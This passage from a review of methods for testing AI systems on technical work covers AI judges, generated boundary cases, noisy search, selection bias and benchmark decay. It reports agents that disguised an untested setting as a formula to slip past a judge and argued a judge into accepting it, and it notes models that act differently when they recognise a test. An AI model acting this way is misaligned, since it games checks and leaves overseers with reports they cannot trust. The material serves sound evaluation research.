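An AI judge can compare a request with an input file without a separate rule for each requirement. Taverniers and colleagues tested one on 12 matched pairs of valid and flawed inputs that they had not used in development. Each flawed input contradicted one explicit requirement that the fixed rules didn't cover. They decided before the test that, to pass, the judge had to find at least 10 of the 12 contradictions and approve at least 11 of the 12 valid inputs unchanged.

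The judge identified all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the 12 valid inputs and sent the other 11 to a human. A test without the valid copies would have given it a perfect score. If 50 of every 1,000 inputs were flawed, a judge with these rates would send about 920 to a human, including about 870 sound ones. Taverniers and colleagues left this judge out of their main evaluations.

The judges in Wang and colleagues' system raised far fewer false alarms. The suite that tests them has 145 scenarios based on records of real runs. Each is either valid or has one planted defect, such as a file for the bare platinum surface where the calculation needs the surface with the molecule on it. Wang and colleagues discarded an earlier, entirely synthetic suite because its explanations for each setting were much less detailed than those real agents write, and the judges rejected sound work for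 that reason alone.

Each verdict was the majority result from three calls to the same model. A warning counted as a detection on flawed work and as a false alarm on valid work. Claude Fable 5 raised 1 false alarm and missed 3 defects. Claude Opus 4.8, which the system uses, raised 2 false alarms and missed 5 defects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 1 defect but raised 10 false alarms.

These judges may have done better partly because most of their questions are narrow. A judge usually reviews one setting at a time, using a rule for that kind of setting and the documentation of the tool involved. Early versions without the documentation objected to a reference calculation that the tool requires. The scores may also be higher because Wang and colleagues tuned the rules on the same kind of scenario harness that they used for the final scores, so the judges may do worse on new cases. Taverniers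 and colleagues used fresh cases, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

An AI judge can also catch evasions that a fixed rule might miss. In the platinum study, the agents chose an energy cutoff of 80 rydbergs without showing that it was high enough. The system accepts a setting as established only if it comes from a calculation, so an agent submitted the number as the result of the formula $x$, with $x = 80$. When a judge rejected this, the agent tried $x \times 1.0$, and the judge rejected that too.

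But an agent can sometimes persuade a judge to accept an untested setting. The same study used a gap of 12 ångströms above the platinum surface without testing whether it was large enough. One judge accepted the gap because the agent argued that earlier runs had used it consistently. A later judge, which could see the full history, rejected the final report because the gap was untested, and the first judge should have rejected the setting for the same reason. A new test then showed that 12 ångströms was enough. The tester has to decide in advance whether a good value without evidence counts as a defect, because that determines whether the later judge's rejection is a detection or a false alarm.

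A suite should also test what happens when the checking stage itself fails. In Wang and colleagues' system, a technical fault in a check never blocks the work, so a value can pass without review if a judge can't be reached. A tester can cut the connection to the judge during a run and see whether the failure appears in the final report.

### When the judge shares the author's mistake

A second opinion helps less when the judge and the author misunderstand the same thing. Suppose the author makes an error in a fraction $a$ of tasks. The judge shares a fraction $s$ of those errors and never catches them, and it misses a fraction $m$ of the rest. The rate of silent failures is

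$$a\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m\,].$$

If $a$ and $m$ are both 10% and the judge shares none of the author's errors, 1% of results are silent failures. If the judge shares one in five of the author's errors, the rate is 2.8%. Even if it caught all the errors it didn't share, the rate would only fall to 2%.

Planted defects mainly measure $m$, because the tester invented them and the judge has no particular tendency to accept them. To estimate $s$, the tester needs wrong results that the author itself produced and an independent oracle exposed, mixed with right results from the same author. The 249 wrong programs that Hamdi and colleagues collected would suit this. The tester should give them to the judge first without the author's explanation and then with it, since a fluent explanation may lead the judge to accept the mistake.

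Using a model from another company as the checker doesn't guarantee independence. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each approved the other's wrong shape functions in four of five runs. Fixed rules can also share a model's mistakes if the same kind of model helps write them. Taverniers and colleagues used Claude and GPT models to help develop their checks and the tests of those checks, and the lead author reviewed the work. A rule written this way gives the same verdict every time, but it can still repeat a misunderstanding held by whoever wrote it.

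## Can boundary cases be generated automatically, and how long do they stay useful?

A person can write a few dozen boundary cases by hand, but a program can produce thousands. Some programs build cases from a description of the problem, such as loads close to the one at which a column buckles, and these cases last because the buckling load doesn't change. Others search for inputs on which a particular AI system starts to fail, and these cases may become outdated with the next model because it may start to fail on different inputs.

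### Drawing cases from a generator

A seeded generator needs a problem template, a range for each number and a reference solver. It draws the numbers at random, fills in the template, computes the answer and keeps only cases that meet acceptance rules, such as the gates that Yang and Wang used. The seed is the number that starts the random draws, so anyone with the program and the seed can recreate the cases.

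Most of the work in generating boundary cases goes into draws that are discarded. If a generator draws column loads evenly between zero and twice the buckling load, only one in a thousand will be within 0.1% of the buckling load, so 20 such cases will take about 20,000 draws. Drawing the gap between the load and the buckling load first, say between 0.1% and 10%, and calculating the load from it takes far fewer draws, but this works only if the buckling load is known. A generator also can't find a kind of failure that its author never thought of, because every case follows the author's template.

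### Bisection, with and without luck

Bisection locates the point at which a system starts to fail. The tester needs one passing and one failing input that differ in a single number, and an oracle that can judge the system's output for any value in between. The tester tries the midpoint, substitutes it for the input that had the same result, and repeats.

A program that applies the small-deflection formula to the column with a 1 mm bow, with a tolerance of 10%, passes at $r = 0.9$, where $r$ is again the load divided by the buckling load. It fails at $r = 1$, where the formula divides by zero.

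| Test | $r$ | Formula (mm) | Large-deflection theory (mm) | Error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 0% | Pass |
| 2 | 0.975 | 40 | 40 | 1% | Pass |
| 3 | 0.9875 | 80 | 75 | 6% | Pass |
| 4 | 0.99375 | 160 | 121 | 32% | Fail |
| 5 | 0.99063 | 107 | 94 | 13% | Fail |
| 6 | 0.98906 | 91 | 84 | 9% | Pass |
| 7 | 0.98984 | 98 | 89 | 11% | Fail |

After seven tests, the boundary lies between 0.98906 and 0.98984. Evenly spaced loads would take over a hundred tests to give the same precision.

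Bisection finds one boundary but doesn't show whether there are others. If the program prints only the size of the deflection, its answer is correct again by coincidence at about 0.4% above the buckling load, where the formula and the theory both give about 244 mm. A tester who started from that load would mistake the coincidence for a region of reliable answers.

Random variation between runs can also lead the search to the wrong boundary. Suppose again that a system solves the column problem 90% of the time at 10% below buckling, 50% at 1% below and 10% at 0.1% below. The tester starts from the two outer loads, runs each new load once and divides the remaining gap by equal factors. The first test is at 1% below, where the system passes half the time. After a pass, the next test is at 0.32% below, where a smooth curve through the three rates gives a 25% chance of success. After a failure,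 it is at 3.2% below, where the chance is 75%. One search in four therefore ends up outside the range from 0.32% to 3.2%. Later tests narrow the interval without correcting the earlier results, so these searches produce a precise but wrong boundary.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes a method that avoids this. It keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary, tests near the middle of that distribution and updates the probabilities after each result, so no single unlucky run decides the outcome. Because neighbouring loads may be almost impossible to tell apart, the method looks for any load whose success rate is within a chosen margin of the target. With 1,000 possible loads and a margin of 10 percentage points around 50%, the main term of the paper's formula gives about 340 runs, compared with 10 for bisection without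 randomness. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of runs. The method also assumes that the success rate never rises again once it starts to fall, which isn't true of the program with the accidental right answer.

### Searching in several directions

When several parameters vary together, the boundary is a surface, and a search along one line finds only one point on it. In *Where Does Balance Break?*, Mukai, Kato and colleagues (2026) searched for settings of a strategy game at which one side wins 60% of its matches, the most they count as balanced. Their program moves each of five parameters up and down, plays 20 matches at each of the ten resulting settings, and then plays 200 more at the most promising one. That setting becomes the next starting point, and the steps get smaller each time.

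A search took about 9,000 matches on average, and 15 of 30 searches came within one percentage point of the target. Random sampling succeeded 1.7% of the time. An estimate from 200 matches is accurate only to within about 7 points when the win rate is near 60%, so some of the 15 successes were probably luck. When Mukai and colleagues replayed these settings with new random seeds, the win rates differed from the first estimates by 1.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so many of the settings were more than a point from the target. A tester who finds boundary cases for an AI system this way should confirm them with new runs.

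Other methods look for two similar inputs that a program treats very differently. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) uses the program derivative, which is the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between their inputs. A high value marks an abrupt change. The calculation needs no reference answers, only a way to measure the distances. *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search* (2019) maps this value for two programs that were supposed to add numbers subject to a limit on the sum. The maps differed, which revealed that one program broke the limit. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) automates the search and tests it on four small functions, including one that classifies body mass index.

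The program derivative can't reveal a boundary that the program doesn't implement. For example, a solver that returns zero deflection on both sides of the buckling load has a derivative of zero there. A high derivative doesn't prove an error either, since the deflection of a curved strip really does jump when the strip snaps through. The tester still needs an oracle to judge each pair.

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of inputs where a neural network handles one correctly and fails on the other. DeepJanus starts with inputs the network handles correctly and pairs each with a slightly altered copy. An evolutionary algorithm then keeps altering the pairs, favouring those that lie near or across the point of failure, contain two similar inputs, and differ from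 pairs already found.

The time needed to generate boundary cases depends on how long the system takes to respond. For a simulated self-driving car, DeepJanus ran for 100 generations with 12 pairs of roads, which required about 1,200 altered roads and a simulated drive on each. Yang and Wang allowed models up to 45 minutes for each of their harder problems. With that limit, 1,200 attempts made one after another could take more than five weeks.

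A search of this kind can also produce invalid inputs, on which a failure doesn't matter. Riccio and Tonella showed people 90 images that a digit classifier with 99.1% accuracy had misclassified, and the people recognised the original digit in 69. Almost all the roads on which a well-trained version of the car failed were too unrealistic to meet US highway design guidelines. In technical work, the tester has to check that each altered problem still has a right response that the oracle can establish.

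### Finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail over a sequence of steps. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applies it to software that prevents aircraft collisions. A learning program chooses a disturbance at each step of a simulation, such as a turn by the other aircraft. It scores points for reaching a near-collision and for using likely disturbances. If one route to a near-collision needs a single 1-in-1,000 event and another needs two independent 1-in-10 events, the second is ten times as likely and scores higher. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path, with a score that also reflects the failure's severity.

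According to *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), adaptive stress testing needs a simulator that can restart from a given state, advance one step at a time, and return each step's probability and whether a failure has occurred. For AI-generated technical work, the tester would need probabilities such as how often users leave out units or a tool returns an error. Logs could give rough estimates, but without them the tester would be guessing which failure is most likely.

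Any single search tool may also find only a narrow range of failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares several tools that alter inputs until an agent fails. The tool that caused the most crashes found mostly similar ones, and the starting points that led to crashes overlapped very little between tools. A tester should therefore use more than one tool and group failures by cause before counting them.

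### Cases written by AI models

AI models can write cases in ordinary language, which numerical search can't. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests customer-service agents without access to their code or instructions. One language model plays a customer and talks to the agent. Another extracts the rules the agent mentions, for example that a customer must give two of four personal details before changing an account. A generator then writes a test for a rule, or applies an instruction such as "omit one required input" to move the test across the boundary. For the account rule, the customer would then give only a date of birth.

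In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 instructions made 11,466 combinations, but the system had only 400 attempts. It learned which instructions to prefer based on whether earlier attempts had produced a usable test and whether the agent had passed it.

An AI auditor that could read the agents' instructions and code then judged the tests. Across four subject areas, 63% to 83% were valid boundary tests of behaviour defined in the instructions or code, compared with 48% to 68% for an earlier method. The rest included tests based on false assumptions and tests of behaviour that the agents weren't required to show. The new tests caught all eight planted faults in an airline agent but only four of eight in a retail agent. The earlier method caught five in the airline agent and two in the retail agent, with fewer than a third as many tests.

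The method can't test a rule that the agent never mentions. It also assumes that the agent usually follows its rules. If the agent consistently states a rule wrongly, the generator may write a test that expects the wrong behaviour, and the agent will pass. For technical work, a tester can let a model write the request but should get the correct answer from an independent oracle.

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) search for tasks that a given language model passes about half the time. For instruction following, they combine 823 plain requests with constraints from a list of 83, such as a length limit. The search tends to add constraints when the model passes too easily and remove them when it fails too often. For the nine models tested, the average predicted pass rate on the tasks found for each model ranged from 35% to 56%, and stronger models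 generally received harder tasks.

Measuring a task's pass rate takes 40 runs per model. Fifty tasks therefore take 2,000 runs of the model under test, plus 18,000 runs of nine reference models to place the tasks on a common scale. The search can only find weaknesses that some combination of the listed requests and constraints would expose. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, avoid a fixed list by training an agent to generate questions that a model can answer confidently and others that it can't.

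### Why cases chosen for one model mislead

A tester who keeps only the cases that one model fails will overstate that model's weakness. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each fails 20% of 1,000 candidate cases. Each model has 100 cases that it always fails, and it fails the other 900 one time in nine. The two sets of 100 are unrelated. The tester runs A once and keeps the 200 or so cases that it fails:

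| Model | Failures when the tester chose the cases | Failures on a new run of the kept cases | Failures on newly drawn cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 56% | 20% |
| B | Not run | 20% | 20% |

Rerunning A removes the failures due to chance, but the kept cases still include all of A's consistent weaknesses and only about a fifth of B's. The suite therefore makes A look nearly three times as unreliable as B, and only newly drawn cases show that the two are equally reliable.

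Real models also differ in which inputs are borderline for them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply in either of two ways. If a prompt was borderline for one model, the odds that it was also borderline for a different model were only 1.07 times as high as for other prompts. For the same model at another provider, they were 2.4 times as high. These prompts test word choice rather than correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about technical problems.

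Extra attempts make the bias worse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, calculates that an outcome with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 392 attempts. A tester who runs each case hundreds of times and keeps any failure can make almost any system look unreliable.

The remedy is to select cases by properties of the problem and test on newly generated cases. A search can still suggest which properties matter. If it finds several failures on columns with clamped ends, the tester can generate 50 new columns with clamped ends and report only the results on those.

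Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, show why the second step matters. They used 40 tasks to choose the best of three ways to organise an AI agent's work, and another 40 to confirm the choice. With one model, a version that planned its work and verified the result beat the basic agent by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks, but the two tied on the second 40. The original lead was only three extra successes in 80 runs. The confirmation set was also small, so the tie doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

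Yang and Wang followed part of this advice. For their easier set, they chose the hardest tenth of the generated problems using only features such as sensitivity and whether textbook shortcuts fail. For the harder set, they drew new cases with fresh seeds, but they had already chosen the designs partly because Sonnet 5 failed on them. Sonnet 5.5 solved 11 of the 25 harder problems that Sonnet 5 missed, and Sonnet 5 solved none that Sonnet 5.5 missed. Part of that gap may come from the choice of designs, which new seeds can't correct.

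### How a suite loses its value

Once a suite is public, its problems and answers can enter the training data of later models, which may then recall an answer instead of working it out. A canary string, a unique piece of text in every file of the suite, offers some protection. Developers can exclude files that contain the string from training data, and a model that can complete it was probably trained on such files. The string doesn't help if someone copies the problems without it.

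Yang and Wang plan to put a canary string in every released file, and they keep a private hold-out of unpublished cases made with new seeds. A system that does much better on the public cases than on the private ones may have memorised them. But the comparison needs many cases. If a system solves 27 of 30 public cases and 21 of 30 private ones, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Private seeds also hide only the numbers in the cases. Yang and Wang plan to publish their generators too, which a developer could use to make unlimited training problems of the same designs. A stronger hold-out would include designs that nobody outside the test team has seen.

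Developers can also fit a system to a suite without training on it. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a checking stage on the same 40 cases, and each version has a true success rate of 80%. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 89% on average, although it is no better than the others. The team should choose a version on one set of cases and measure it on another. The second set becomes less reliable in the same way if the team consults it after every change.

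A suite also stops distinguishing between systems when they all score near the top. Wang, Yu and Zhang give the example of a Claude Opus and a Qwen Plus model that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but differed by more than 20 points on a harder set. Yang and Wang kept their easier problems for comparison after the best models exceeded a preset limit of 80%, and built a harder set of 25 problems, but seven models already solve at least 22 of them. A tester with a generator can respond by allowing cases closer to the critical value, if the oracle is still accurate there.

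Some recent models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and may then take more care than in ordinary work. Boundary suites are easy to recognise if every load is 99.9% of the buckling load or half the problems are impossible. A tester can make recognition harder by copying the style of real requests, sending each case in a separate session and mixing the cases with ordinary work. Comparing the results with a checked sample of real requests helps show whether the system behaves differently in use.

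Finally, the system itself may change. Chauvin and colleagues used their borderline prompts to monitor 53 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, because even a tiny change to a model can make it strongly favor one reply to such a prompt. They sent up to five prompts to each endpoint three times a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight endpoints. One change matched a provider's announcement that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the rate of change may differ for leading models.

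Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, far less than running a full boundary suite. Testers can use it to decide when to run the suite again, though it doesn't show whether the technical work has got better or worse. They should then repeat the old cases, to compare the two versions on the same problems, and draw new ones, because cases that were borderline for the old version may be easy or far too hard for the new one.
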